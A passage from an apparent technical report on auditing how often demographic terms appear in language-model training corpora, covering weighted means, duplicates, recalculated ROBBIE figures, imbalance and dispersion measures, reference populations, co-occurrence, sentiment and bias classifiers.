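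Extra training passes over a corpus change the weighted mean only if the term's frequency there differs from its frequency in the rest of the data. If a model were trained on the ROBBIE version of Wikipedia five times and on the other corpora once, Wikipedia's weight would grow from 0.9% to 4.3%. The mean for "female" would rise only from 3.47% to 3.48%, because the word is about as common on Wikipedia as in Common Crawl.

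Repeating the entire mix leaves each corpus's share about the same. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of ways to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, reports that the OLMo 2 developers trained their 7-billion-parameter model on one pass through the main mix, the 13-billion model on 1.2 passes and the 32-billion model on 1.5. One audit of the mix can cover all three models if the partial passes are representative of the whole. The same applies to a run that stops early, such as that of the larger Olmo 3 model, which was trained on 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in its mix.

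Selective repetition is harder to handle. The Olmo 3 developers repeated some documents more often than others, based on a measure of quality. A single weight for "web pages" cannot account for this, because the pages repeated most often may mention different groups from the rest. The auditor needs the number of repetitions for each document, or at least for each quality band.

For OPEN-1B, an auditor could avoid weights by counting terms directly in the training text. Donaghy and colleagues released the full pretraining dataset and made the document order depend only on published settings, so anyone can reconstruct the training sequence. Training covered about 89% of one pass through the dataset and repeated no documents.

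### Duplicate documents

A corpus can also contain repeated documents. Elazar and colleagues looked for exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of each document. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus modelled on the training data of the first LLaMA, have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus. In the Pile, 139 million of 210.6 million documents do.

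These 139 million documents contain only 64.6 million different texts. Keeping one copy of each would remove about 74 million documents, or 35% of the Pile. The Pile's creators included many of the copies on purpose, to give certain sources more weight.

The auditor should count these deliberate copies when measuring what a model was trained on, because the model learned from each one, but should count each text only once when measuring how often writers mention a group. The auditor also has to check whether the stored files contain the copies. The Pile stores its copies, so a simple count includes them. The software that Soldaini and colleagues built for Dolma can instead repeat a source by rereading the same files while it assembles the training data. A count of the stored files would then miss the repetition, and the auditor would have to add it through the weights. If the corpus already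 contains the copies, adding the repetition to the weights would count them twice.

Accidental copies can distort the figures for rare terms. In OSCAR, another web corpus, Elazar and colleagues found 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which made up 0.4% of the corpus's documents. If a notice that common contained "transgender", its copies alone would make up a larger share of documents than all those containing the term in ROBBIE (0.30%).

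Searching for exact copies misses pages that share a template but differ in small details. C4 has no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found groups of these pages in it, including phone directory pages that differ only in the number. If a website's template contains a demographic term, its pages could still affect the count.

The same document can also appear in more than one corpus. Esiobu and colleagues removed duplicates from Common Crawl, but they do not mention comparing it with the other three corpora. Common Crawl probably contains some of the Wikipedia articles and OpenWebText2 pages, which the pooled count would then include twice. The effect on the mean must be small, because the three smaller corpora make up only 3.5% of the documents.

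### Differences that pooling hides

A mean dominated by one corpus gives little information about the others. "Catholic" is more common than "muslim" in the pooled ROBBIE documents (1.60% vs. 1.16%) but less common in OpenWebText2 (0.90% vs. 1.58%). "White" is more common than "black" in the pooled documents but less common in HackerNews (3.65% vs. 4.02%), which also reverses the pooled order of "female" and "male". If a developer gave HackerNews or OpenWebText2 a large mixing weight, the pooled figures would describe the resulting training set poorly.

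Pooling cannot reverse the order of two terms if it is the same in every corpus. If "female" is more common than "male" in each one, it is also more common in the pooled documents, because each corpus has the same weight for both terms.

A reversal is possible when an auditor compares two training sets with different mixes. Suppose that a developer's first training set consists of 80% general web pages and 20% technical pages, and the second of half each:

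| | General web pages with "female" | Technical pages with "female" | All pages with "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set (80% general) | 4.0% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Second training set (50% general) | 4.5% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

"Female" became more common in both kinds of text, but its overall frequency fell because the developer added so many technical pages. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the developer's sources had started to mention women less, or that a filter had removed pages about them. To separate the two effects, the auditor can apply the first set's weights to the second set's frequencies. This gives 3.7%, which shows that the overall frequency would have risen if the mix had stayed the same.

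### Published means that are too high

If no weight is negative, a weighted mean must lie between the smallest and largest figures that go into it. For "female", that range is 0.94% to 3.75%. This gives a quick check on a published table. ROBBIE's tables list 40 descriptors on four axes, and seven of those descriptors fail the check because their weighted mean is higher than the figure for every corpus.

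| Descriptor | Highest figure for any corpus | Mean recalculated from document counts | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 7.73% | 7.68% | 7.76% |
| older | 4.49% | 4.44% | 4.51% |
| religious | 2.98% | 2.96% | 2.99% |
| younger | 2.80% | 2.77% | 2.83% |
| male | 2.70% | 2.68% | 2.72% |
| feminine | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.34% |
| stud | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.14% |

Rounding does not explain this. A published 2.72% could be as low as 2.715% before rounding, and a published 2.70% almost as high as 2.705%, but that still leaves a gap. The excess for "religious", "feminine" and "stud" is only 0.01 points, which is close to what rounding could produce. However, the smaller corpora should have pulled these means slightly below the Common Crawl figure.

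The other descriptors have the same problem, but less visibly. When all 40 means are recalculated from the document counts, 29 are lower than the published figures, 11 match and none is higher. The largest gap is for "old", with a recalculated mean of 14.34% against a published 14.49%. Typing errors would probably have gone in both directions, so a single cause seems more likely.

Esiobu and colleagues do not mention the discrepancy. They state only that they weighted the means by the number of documents in each dataset. They also released analysis code, but the overview of their project, ROBBIE, does not mention term counts in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It covers the bias tests, the models and the methods for reducing bias.

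A fifth corpus, included in the means but missing from the tables, might explain the gap. It would have to consist of long documents, such as books, which contain almost any common word. If nearly all of them contained "old", about 1.2 million such documents would be enough to produce the gap for that word. This would also fit the lack of a gap for "trans", "transgender" and "lgbtq", since older books rarely use them. But this is only a guess, and the means and the columns may equally well come from different runs of the count or different versions of the corpora. Until the source of the means is clear, readers should also treat the standard deviations in the same tables with caution.

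The errors are small, and the main findings still hold. "Female" is still more common than "male", and "christian" is still the most common religious descriptor. Close rankings do change, though. "Feminine" is third on the gender and sex axis in the published table but fifth after recalculation, behind "lgbt" and "trans".

Auditors could make such problems easy to trace by publishing the total number of documents in each corpus and the number that match each term. Readers could then recalculate the means with any weights they like, without relying on rounded percentages. Token totals would let them convert between documents and tokens.

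The audit should also give the unit of each weight. *NeoMME* (2026), which presents a model for text and images, lists weights for 58 text datasets and warns that these are settings for the sampling software, not measured shares of tokens or documents. A collection of English PDFs and a collection of web pages each have a weight of about 0.073. If the software picks documents at these rates and the PDFs are longer than the web pages, the PDFs will supply more of the tokens.

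Finally, the figures should cover only text that went into training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, applies this standard to the size of the data, giving developers credit for reporting what they used to build the model, not what they acquired and left unused. It also asks for each language's share as a proportion of documents, to two significant figures. That is precise enough for a language with a large share, but a reader who wants to check a weighted mean to the second decimal place needs the counts.

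## Using the standard deviation as a measure of imbalance

A weighted mean gives the frequency of one term. To find out how unevenly groups appear, an auditor has to compare terms. Esiobu and colleagues did this with the standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers in a set typically lie from their mean. For n numbers x₁ to xₙ with mean m, the usual formula is

s = √( ((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) ÷ (n − 1) )

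ROBBIE contains two standard deviations that are easy to confuse. The across-corpus standard deviation measures how much the frequency of one term, such as "female", differs between corpora. The within-axis standard deviation measures how much the frequencies of all the terms on one axis differ from each other. Only the within-axis standard deviation measures imbalance between groups. A term could be equally common in every corpus, with an across-corpus standard deviation of zero, and still be a hundred times rarer than another term on its axis.

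### One term over several corpora

The across-corpus figures appear to be in a column headed "Std" in the descriptor tables. Esiobu and colleagues do not define the column, and its values do not follow from the percentages next to them. For "female", the entry is 0.22, but the standard deviation of the word's frequencies in the four corpora is about 1.27 percentage points if each corpus counts equally and 0.16 if each is weighted by its number of documents.

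Over the four corpora, the frequency of "transgender" varies almost twice as much as that of "feminine" (0.22 points against 0.12), but the published column lists 0.01 for "transgender" and 0.10 for "feminine". A different unit or a constant factor cannot explain this reversal, because either would keep the two terms in the same order.

The published standard deviations make more sense if they are fractions, so that 0.22 means 22 percentage points, and if they cover corpora that the tables leave out. Suppose there were two more corpora, both of books, in which 45% of documents contain "female", 91% contain "old" and almost none contain "lgbtq". The standard deviations over all six corpora would then be 0.22, 0.41 and 0.00, as published. That would fit the earlier guess that a missing corpus of long documents raised the published means. Until someone confirms this explanation, the standard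 deviation column is best ignored.

Anyone who needs an across-corpus figure can calculate it from the four percentages, but should state the weights. Weighting by documents makes almost every term look stable, because Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents and its percentage is therefore always close to the weighted mean.

### The terms of one axis against each other

Esiobu and colleagues list the within-axis figures in a separate table beside bias scores for two chatbots, and find no strong relation between the figures and the scores. They do not show their calculation, but readers can reconstruct it from the weighted means of the ten most common terms on each axis. For gender and sex, these means are 3.51, 2.72, 0.34, 0.34, 0.34, 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.14 percent.

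1. The ten figures add up to 8.33, so their mean is 0.833%.
2. The squared difference from the mean is 7.17 for "female", 3.56 for "male" and 2.65 for the other eight terms together, or 13.38 in all.
3. Dividing by nine gives 1.486.
4. The square root is 1.22 percentage points. As a fraction this is 0.0122, the published figure.

The same steps work for the other three axes. For religion, they give 0.0110 instead of 0.0109, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the ten means.

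| Axis | Mean of the ten terms | Standard deviation, recalculated | Published figure | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.74% | 4.74 points | 0.0474 | 1.00 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.90% | 3.09 points | 0.0309 | 1.06 |
| Gender and sex | 0.83% | 1.22 points | 0.0122 | 1.46 |
| Religion | 1.41% | 1.10 points | 0.0109 | 0.78 |

Recalculating the means for gender and sex from the document counts first would give a standard deviation of 0.0120, so Esiobu and colleagues evidently calculated the published standard deviations from the same slightly high means. They also used the sample formula, since dividing by ten instead of nine would give 0.0116.

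That version is debatable here because the ten terms are the most common ones on the list, not a random sample. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023), which compares measures for image datasets, leaves out such corrections because a model learns from one particular dataset, whatever population it came from. The choice matters little as long as auditors use the same version throughout.

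### Why age comes first

Age has the largest standard deviation of the four axes, almost four times that of gender and sex, mainly because "old" and "young" are very common words. If every term on an axis became twice as common, the standard deviation would double, even though the ratios between groups would stay the same.

The coefficient of variation, in the last column of the table, removes this effect. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so doubling every frequency leaves it unchanged. Gender and sex ranks first by a wide margin, and age is close to race.

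The difference matters most when an auditor compares corpora. For the ten gender and sex terms, the standard deviation is 1.21 points in Common Crawl but only 0.40 in HackerNews, because HackerNews users mention gender less often. The coefficient of variation is 1.47 in Common Crawl and 1.61 in HackerNews, so the HackerNews terms are, if anything, slightly less even. An auditor who compared only the standard deviations could wrongly conclude that HackerNews is three times as balanced.

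### A few terms decide the result

Because the formula squares each difference, one or two very common terms can account for most of the total. On the gender and sex axis, "female" and "male" contribute 80% of the total. The standard deviation of the other eight terms is 0.0008, a fifteenth of the published figure.

The standard deviation for gender and sex is almost useless as a measure of how unequally the text treats women and men. If "female" and "male" were equally common, at 3.115% each, it would fall only from 0.0122 to 0.0120, because nearly all of it reflects the gap between these two words and words such as "transgender" and "queer". An auditor who wants to compare women with men should compare the two frequencies directly, or use pronouns.

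On the race axis, the two dominant terms are "white" and "black", which often refer to colours. Dropping both cuts the published standard deviation by more than half, from 0.0309 to about 0.0144, and the coefficient of variation from 1.06 to 0.91. Dropping "old" and "young" has a similar effect on the age axis, where the standard deviation falls to 0.0169.

The standard deviation also does not depend on which term has which frequency. If "muslim" and "christian" swapped frequencies in the religion table, it would still be 0.0109. Readers therefore need to see the frequencies alongside it to tell which groups are underrepresented.

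### List length and synonyms

Esiobu and colleagues also report a standard deviation over all the terms in each axis, which is lower than the figure for the top ten. They do not state how many terms each axis has, but the mean and standard deviation they report determine the number to within a term or two. The table below uses these estimates.

| Axis | Terms (estimate) | Standard deviation, top ten | Standard deviation, all | Coefficient of variation, top ten | Coefficient of variation, all |
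|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 64 | 0.0122 | 0.0055 | 1.46 | 3.9 |
| Age | 61 | 0.0474 | 0.0254 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| Race and ethnicity | 32 | 0.0309 | 0.0214 | 1.06 | 2.3 |
| Religion | 49 | 0.0109 | 0.0073 | 0.78 | 2.1 |

The longer lists add dozens of rare terms, such as "genderfluid" and "Zoroastrian". These all lie near zero, so they lower the standard deviation. They lower the mean by a larger proportion, so the coefficient of variation rises. An auditor who added fifty obscure terms to a list could therefore report that imbalance had fallen or risen, depending on the measure, without any change in the text. Adding terms can also change how the axes rank. The gender and sex axis has a higher standard deviation than religion over the top ten terms but a lower one over all terms.

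Part of the problem is that the coefficient of variation has a maximum that depends on the number of terms in the list. The maximum occurs when one term has all the mentions, and it equals the square root of the number of terms, which is 3.2 for ten terms and 8 for 64. Dividing the coefficient by this maximum gives what Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call the normalized standard deviation, which runs from 0 for perfect balance to 1 for a single dominant term. For gender and sex, it is 0.46 over the top ten terms and 0.49 over all 64. Using the full list instead of the top ten also raises it from 0.34 to 0.40 for race, from 0.32 to 0.40 for age and from 0.25 to 0.31 for religion. The normalized standard deviation therefore still depends on the list, but far less than the coefficient of variation does.

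No formula can correct for a list that names some groups more often than others. In the 2022 version of the list, 32 of the 60 age terms are exact ages, and each age appears twice, as in "20-year-old" and "twenty-year-old". Smith and colleagues noticed a related effect when measuring how a chatbot's replies varied in style. Splitting one style into several near-synonyms, such as "sympathetic" and "empathetic", made the variance smaller, so they added a second measure that combines similar styles before calculating the variance.

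The religion axis shows how much grouping can matter. Its ten most common terms include three that name no faith ("religious", "spiritual" and "secular") and three for Christians ("christian", "catholic" and "methodist"). Removing the first three and merging the Christian terms leaves five faiths. The merged frequency for Christians must be between 3.35% (if every document with "catholic" or "methodist" also contains "christian") and 5.32% (if none does).

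Grouping the ten religion words into five faiths raises the normalized standard deviation from 0.25 to between 0.42 and 0.54. Religion looked like the most even of the four axes only because the list splits one large group into several words. After grouping, it may be as uneven as gender and sex.

### Other measures of imbalance

Ecologists and economists have long measured how evenly things fall into categories, and auditors can use their formulas. In ROBBIE, "christian" appears in 3.35% of documents, "jewish" in 1.35%, "muslim" in 1.16%, "hindu" in 0.37% and "buddhist" in 0.35%. Most of the formulas need shares that add up to 1. Dividing each percentage by their total, 6.58, gives shares of 0.509, 0.205, 0.176, 0.056 and 0.053. These are shares of mentions, because a document that contains both "christian" and "muslim" counts once for each.

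In the table, p stands for the share of a group and k for the number of groups.

| Measure | Formula | Result | Result if all five were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance ratio | largest p ÷ smallest p | 9.6 | 1 |
| Largest share (Berger-Parker index) | largest p | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ p ln p | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Shannon evenness | H ÷ ln k | 0.80 | 1 |
| Effective number of groups | e to the power of H | 3.6 | 5 |
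| Simpson's reciprocal | 1 ÷ Σ p² | 3.0 | 5 |
| Normalized standard deviation | coefficient of variation ÷ √k | 0.42 | 0 |

The ratio is the simplest measure to explain. For example, "christian" is almost ten times as common as "buddhist". But the ratio depends only on the two extremes, so the frequencies of the other three faiths could vary freely between them without changing it. Very rare or missing terms are also a problem. In HackerNews, "methodist" rounds to 0.00% of documents, so dividing by its frequency could give an enormous or undefined ratio.

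Entropy measures how hard it is to guess which group a randomly chosen mention refers to. A value of 1.29 means little to most readers, so converting it to an effective number of groups is more useful. By that measure, the five faiths are about as diverse as 3.6 equally common ones. Simpson's reciprocal has the same interpretation, but it is lower because it gives more weight to the largest groups.

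Evenness can hide missing groups when k is the number of groups that occur, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues define it. A corpus that mentioned only Christians and Muslims, equally often, would score a perfect 1. An auditor with a fixed list of groups can avoid this by setting k to the number of groups on the list, including any with no mentions.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied these measures to the apparent age, race and gender of people in 20 collections of photographs. Evenness and the normalized standard deviation ranked the collections in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The imbalance ratio often disagreed with the other measures when there were more than two groups. The researchers recommend using either the effective number of groups or Simpson's reciprocal, together with one measure of evenness. If a quick summary is enough, they recommend the largest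 share alone. They tested only images, but the imbalance ratio's weakness comes from its formula and would also affect text.

### Distance from a reference population

All the measures so far treat equal shares as perfect balance. Total variation distance lets the auditor choose another standard. With p for a group's share in the text and q for its share in the reference, it is

½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

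The result is the share of mentions that would have to move between groups for the text to match the reference. The distance between the five faiths' shares and equal shares of 20% each is 0.31, so 31% of the mentions would have to move.

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, use this distance to score how well the participants in a survey match the world's population, and suggest it for auditing training data too. They prefer it to Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure from information theory, which has no upper limit and is undefined if the sample includes a group missing from the reference. They also prefer it to Hellinger distance, which has no such simple interpretation.

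Their results show that this measure also depends on the categories. Their index is 1 minus the distance, so a perfect match scores 1. For an international survey about AI with about 1,000 participants per round, the index averaged 0.99 when participants were grouped by gender alone, but 0.34 when the same participants were grouped by combinations of country, gender and age.

The distance also gives small groups very little weight. If a group makes up 1% of the reference and the text never mentions it, its absence adds at most 0.01 to the distance. Its members might reasonably think this too low. Hadfield and Konya recommend a second figure for surveys, the sum of q² ÷ p over all groups, which grows quickly when a group falls far short of its target. For the five faiths and equal shares, this sum is 1.96, compared with 1 for a perfect match. "Hindu" and "buddhist" account for three quarters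 of the 1.96.

### Measures from corpus linguistics

Linguists have their own measures, called dispersion measures, of whether a word is common across a corpus or only in certain texts. *Dispersion Measures as Predictors of Lexical Decision Time* (Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) gives an example from YouTube subtitles. "Very" and "yeah" each occur about 330,000 times, but "very" occurs on 35,000 channels and "yeah" on only 19,000.

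Range, the simplest of these measures, is the share of a corpus's parts that contain the word. It is the same as document frequency when the parts are single documents, but it is useless when the parts are the four ROBBIE corpora, because nearly every term occurs in all four.

Juilland's D is 1 − (coefficient of variation ÷ √(n − 1)), where n is the number of parts and the coefficient of variation uses the population standard deviation (dividing by n). A word that is equally common in every part scores 1. Across the four ROBBIE corpora, "christian" scores 0.70 and "methodist" scores 0.53. The score for "methodist" is lower mainly because the word is so rare in HackerNews and OpenWebText2.

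Gries's deviation of proportions is a total variation distance with corpora in place of groups. It compares each corpus's share of a word's occurrences with its share of the whole text. A score of 0 means a perfectly even spread. With documents as the unit, "christian" scores 0.011 and "methodist" 0.019. Both scores are close to zero because most of the documents come from Common Crawl, which also dominates the weighted mean.

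An evenly spread word has a high D but a low deviation of proportions. Some researchers reverse the scale of the deviation of proportions so that the two measures agree. tlda's *dispersion analysis*, a guide to a software package for these measures, warns that the mixture of scales can cause confusion, so an auditor should state which end means "even".

Nohejl and Watanabe used 11 datasets in five languages to test whether such measures predict how quickly people recognize words, how familiar the words are and how hard they seem. The logarithm of range, counted over videos or channels, predicted these better than frequency or any of the more complex formulas. This somewhat supports counting documents instead of occurrences, although the tests involved human readers, not language models.

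In a review of a book by the linguist Stefan Gries, Platt reports that all the most common dispersion measures correlate strongly with frequency in Gries's example corpora, often above 90%. Like the standard deviation, they partly measure how common a word is.

### Whether equal mention is the right target

An auditor who reports a standard deviation, an entropy or a ratio has chosen equality as the target, perhaps without noticing. The choice of target can matter more than the choice of formula. The next table compares the text on the five faiths with equal shares and with two invented countries, one mostly Christian and one mostly Hindu. The square-root targets are a compromise that Hadfield and Konya use when they plan surveys. They take the square root of each population share and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which raises the shares of small groups and lowers those of large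 ones.

| Target | Christian | Jewish | Muslim | Hindu | Buddhist | Distance from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Population of country A | 80% | 4% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 0.29 |
| Square-root target for A | 50% | 11% | 16% | 11% | 11% | 0.12 |
| Population of country B | 3% | 1% | 14% | 80% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Square-root target for B | 10% | 6% | 22% | 53% | 8% | 0.55 |

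The same counts can look fairly balanced or badly skewed depending on the target, and even the direction of the imbalance can change. Christians get 51% of the mentions, which is far too many if the target is equal shares for each religion, but too few if the target is the population of country A, which is 80% Christian.

The case for equality is that a model should write competently about any group, however small. A Buddhist who asks about a funeral needs as good an answer as a Christian does, and the model can learn to give one only from text about Buddhists. Equality also means the auditor doesn't have to choose a population to compare against. Researchers who study image datasets often use this standard. *Biased Heritage*, for instance, uses a measure from *DSAP* (2023) that compares each dataset with an ideal version in which every group is the same size.

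Equal mention works best as a target for a few broad groups. It is a strange target for a list of words, since nobody would expect writers to mention 95-year-olds as often as young people. It also depends on which words the list's author chose. If the list includes "catholic" and "methodist" as well as "christian", but only "muslim" for Muslims, equal mention of every entry gives Christians three times the share of Muslims.

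Population shares avoid this, because splitting a group also splits its share. Hadfield and Konya base their index on the principle of one person, one unit of representativeness. They call this a defensible default but not the only one, and let users substitute another population. For a product with a known audience, the obvious population to use is the people who will use the product or be affected by it, which is also the standard in the EU's AI Act.

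But some population figures reflect inequalities that a developer may not want to reproduce. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) measured how often male and female words appear near the names of 220 occupations in samples from Dolma. They scored each sector by total variation distance and treated a low score as close to an even split. Construction scored 0.37, or a split of about 87 to 13 in favour of men, while healthcare support scored 0.01, which is almost even.

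Women hold most caregiving jobs in the United States, so text that mentions women and men equally in those jobs under-represents women relative to the actual workforce. If women held 85% of the jobs in a sector and received half the mentions, the gap between the two shares would be 0.35. Thaler and colleagues found that Dolma generally under-represents women compared with real occupations. Matching mentions to the workforce would correct that, but it would also mean keeping mentions of construction workers overwhelmingly male.

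Neither target accounts for how people write. Majority traits often go unstated, so a text about country A might constantly discuss Christians but seldom use the word. Raising the count to 80% would require writers to mention religion where it is irrelevant. More mentions are also not always better, since they can come from hostile text. Esiobu and colleagues similarly note that treating everyone identically may not be the best goal for models, because some topics call for extra care to avoid repeating painful stereotypes.

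Instead of comparing shares, an auditor could ask whether there is enough text about each group. "Buddhist" appears in 0.35% of the ROBBIE documents, which looks low next to 3.35% for "christian" but amounts to about 2.3 million documents. In HackerNews, a share of 0.12% amounts to only about 1,000. Whether either number is enough depends on what the documents contain and how much text a model needs to learn about a group, which an auditor cannot determine from term counts alone.

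An ideal distribution is often unnecessary, though. To check whether a new version of a corpus mentions some groups less often, a developer can use the old version as the reference. The total variation distance then measures how much the mix of groups has changed, and the individual frequencies show which groups are mentioned less.

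## Checking the context of the terms and the effect of filtering

Two groups can have the same count in a text that describes them very differently. Suppose a newspaper archive contains 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 mention "Norwegian" and another 1,000 mention "Romanian". Many of the Norwegian articles are about skiing, and many of the Romanian ones are about crime. Both words have a document frequency of 1%, so any measure based on counts would show no imbalance between them. An auditor has to look at the words around each term to notice the problem.

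### Counting words that appear together

An audit can count two words as co-occurring if they appear in the same document, sentence or short window of words. Documents are the easiest unit, but the words in a long document may have nothing to do with each other. Sentences are stricter, but they miss the link between "Romanian" and "arrested" in "The driver is Romanian. Police arrested him on Monday." A window of ten words on either side can catch it if the program lets the window cross the full stop. With any of these units, "Police arrested a man who had robbed a Romanian tourist" counts as much as a sentence about a Romanian suspect.

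Researchers have counted male and female words near the names of occupations in Dolma, for instance, and racial terms near the names of diseases in other corpora. Raw counts are hard to interpret because a common word co-occurs with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(x, y) = ln( p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) )

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of documents (or windows) that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. In the archive, suppose that "arrested" appears in 2,000 articles, or 2%. By chance alone, about 20 of the 1,000 Romanian articles would contain it, and about 20 of the Norwegian ones. If the real numbers are 80 and 10, then

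- for "Romanian", PMI = ln(0.0008 ÷ (0.01 × 0.02)) = ln 4 = 1.39
- for "Norwegian", PMI = ln(0.0001 ÷ (0.01 × 0.02)) = ln 0.5 = −0.69

A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as they would by chance. The two results differ by 2.08, or ln 8, so "arrested" is eight times as likely in a Romanian article as in a Norwegian one.

*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) proposes this difference as a measure of bias and shows how to calculate its margin of error. If the word is fairly rare near both groups, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(1/80 + 1/10), or about 0.66, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. Most of that uncertainty comes from the ten Norwegian articles.

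The measure was tested on Wikipedia articles from 2014. "Nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words such as "she" and "daughter" as near male ones. Across a list of occupations, the measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. Two measures based on word embeddings had similar correlations (0.71 each), but an auditor cannot trace an embedding score back to particular passages.

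Embedding measures of gender bias also depend on word frequency, which is a drawback for this kind of audit because some descriptors are hundreds of times as common as others. According to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), these measures tend to rate common words as male. The dependence on frequency remained even after the researchers shuffled the words of the corpus at random, which destroys any real association. The PMI measure showed no such dependence, although it leaned slightly towards male at every frequency.

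PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a word occurs only once in the archive, in a Romanian article, its PMI with "Romanian" is ln 100, or 4.6, far above the figure for "arrested". Setting a minimum count avoids this problem. Valentini and colleagues, for example, ignored words that occurred fewer than 100 times.

Even a reliable association may be weak evidence of how writers describe a group. In *The Pile*, the paper that introduced the corpus of that name, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) looked for words that share sentences with demographic terms. "Radical" often appeared with "muslim", and "rational" with "atheist". But "religious" also often appeared with "atheist", presumably because people who discuss atheism also discuss religion. For race, they searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", which excludes uses of "black" and "white" as colours but also misses phrases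 such as "black voters".

### Sentiment around a term

Sentiment analysis gives words or passages a score from negative to positive. An auditor can average the scores of the text around each term and compare the averages between groups.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the sentiment of words appearing near "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4, a cleaned web corpus. Among words with a clear sentiment, 73.2% of those in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles, so a corpus with a different mix of news sources could give a different result.

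Elazar and colleagues scored whole sentences in nine corpora. They searched for male and female pronouns, the names of major religions, and racial phrases such as "black" followed by "man", "woman" or "people". For most terms, the average score was neutral or slightly positive and differed little between corpora. The exception was phrases with "black", which had more negative averages in every corpus.

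This conflicts with the earlier result from *The Pile*, where the average was negative for every racial group. Both teams analysed the Pile, so a difference in the text is unlikely to be the reason. Elazar and colleagues think the cause is the method, since they scored complete sentences and Gao and colleagues scored only the words that most often appeared with each term. The word "murder" gets a negative score in any context, but a sentence about a jury clearing someone of murder may get a neutral or positive one. Another reason for the negative averages, according to Gao and colleagues, is that news reports often use phrases such as "asian man" for suspects.

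Whether a group's score is above or below zero thus depends heavily on the method. Comparisons between groups were more consistent, at least for race, where "black" had the lowest score in both studies. For religion, small changes to the search term can affect the score. "Jew" had the lowest score of the religious terms in the Pile, perhaps because some people use it as an insult. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for "Jewish" instead.

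Sentiment also differs from bias. A report of an attack on a mosque is negative, but it need not be hostile to Muslims. The claim that all Arabs are rich is a stereotype, but a sentiment program might well give it a positive score.

### Classifiers that look for biased passages

A classifier can judge a whole passage, including implications that no single word carries. Elazar and colleagues compared a classifier with a list of toxic terms. In C4, the list found toxic language in 0.01% of documents and the classifier in 5.75%. The list's figure is low mostly because the developers of C4 had already removed documents containing words from a similar list. The list's highest figure was 17.0%, for a collection of academic papers. One match was enough to mark a document as toxic, so longer documents were more likely to be marked.

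Majumdar and colleagues tested how well language models detect bias against particular groups. They combined 12 existing datasets into a collection of 46,781 English texts, including hate speech, stereotypes and assumptions about which gender does which job. About 70% of the texts are biased. For each text, a model had to decide which of nine demographic axes the bias targets, if any.

They compared prompted models, which received written instructions and up to ten labelled examples, with much smaller fine-tuned models, which had extra training on about half of the texts. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged texts that are biased with the share of biased texts that the model flags.

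| Detector | F1 score | Unbiased texts wrongly flagged | Biased texts missed | All axes correct | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 83.4% | 102 ms |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 92.0 | 32.8% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 13 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 88.8 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 64.8% | 591 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, prompted | 75.2 | 18.6% | 35.9% | 48.6% | 371 ms |

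The F1 scores make the models look better than they are. Most of the texts are biased, so a program that flagged every text would score about 82. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest F1 score of the prompted models, but it flagged more than half of the unbiased texts as biased.

False alarms matter more in a real corpus, where biased passages are rarer. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 passages are biased. With the error rates of DeBERTa-v2-XL, the best detector in the table, an auditor would find 953 of the 1,000 biased passages but would also flag 22,275 unbiased ones. About 96% of the flagged passages would be false alarms. The real figure might be lower, since many of the unbiased test texts mention identity groups and are harder to judge than ordinary web pages. An auditor should read a sample of the flagged passages for each group before comparing groups, because the false alarm rate may differ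 between them.

Llama Guard, a detector Meta built to screen conversations with chatbots, scored 90.1 on one set of hateful posts but only 35.9 and 16.8 on two sets of stereotypes. Bias based on nationality or physical appearance was harder to detect than other kinds. The fine-tuned models had particular trouble with texts aimed at two groups at once. RoBERTa-large missed bias targeting both gender and sexual orientation more often than bias targeting only one, by up to 44 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples, the gap was 16 points.

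All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and an auditor in late 2026 can choose much stronger ones, but the amount of computing required is still a limit. Checking the 665 million documents in the ROBBIE corpora one after another would take about 100 days at 13 milliseconds per document and more than 12 years at 591 milliseconds. Running many copies of a model at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing, so a random sample is usually the sensible choice.

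### How filters change what remains

Before training on web pages, developers usually remove text they consider harmful, poorly written or in the wrong language. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined 55 technical reports and found eight strategies just for removing harmful content.

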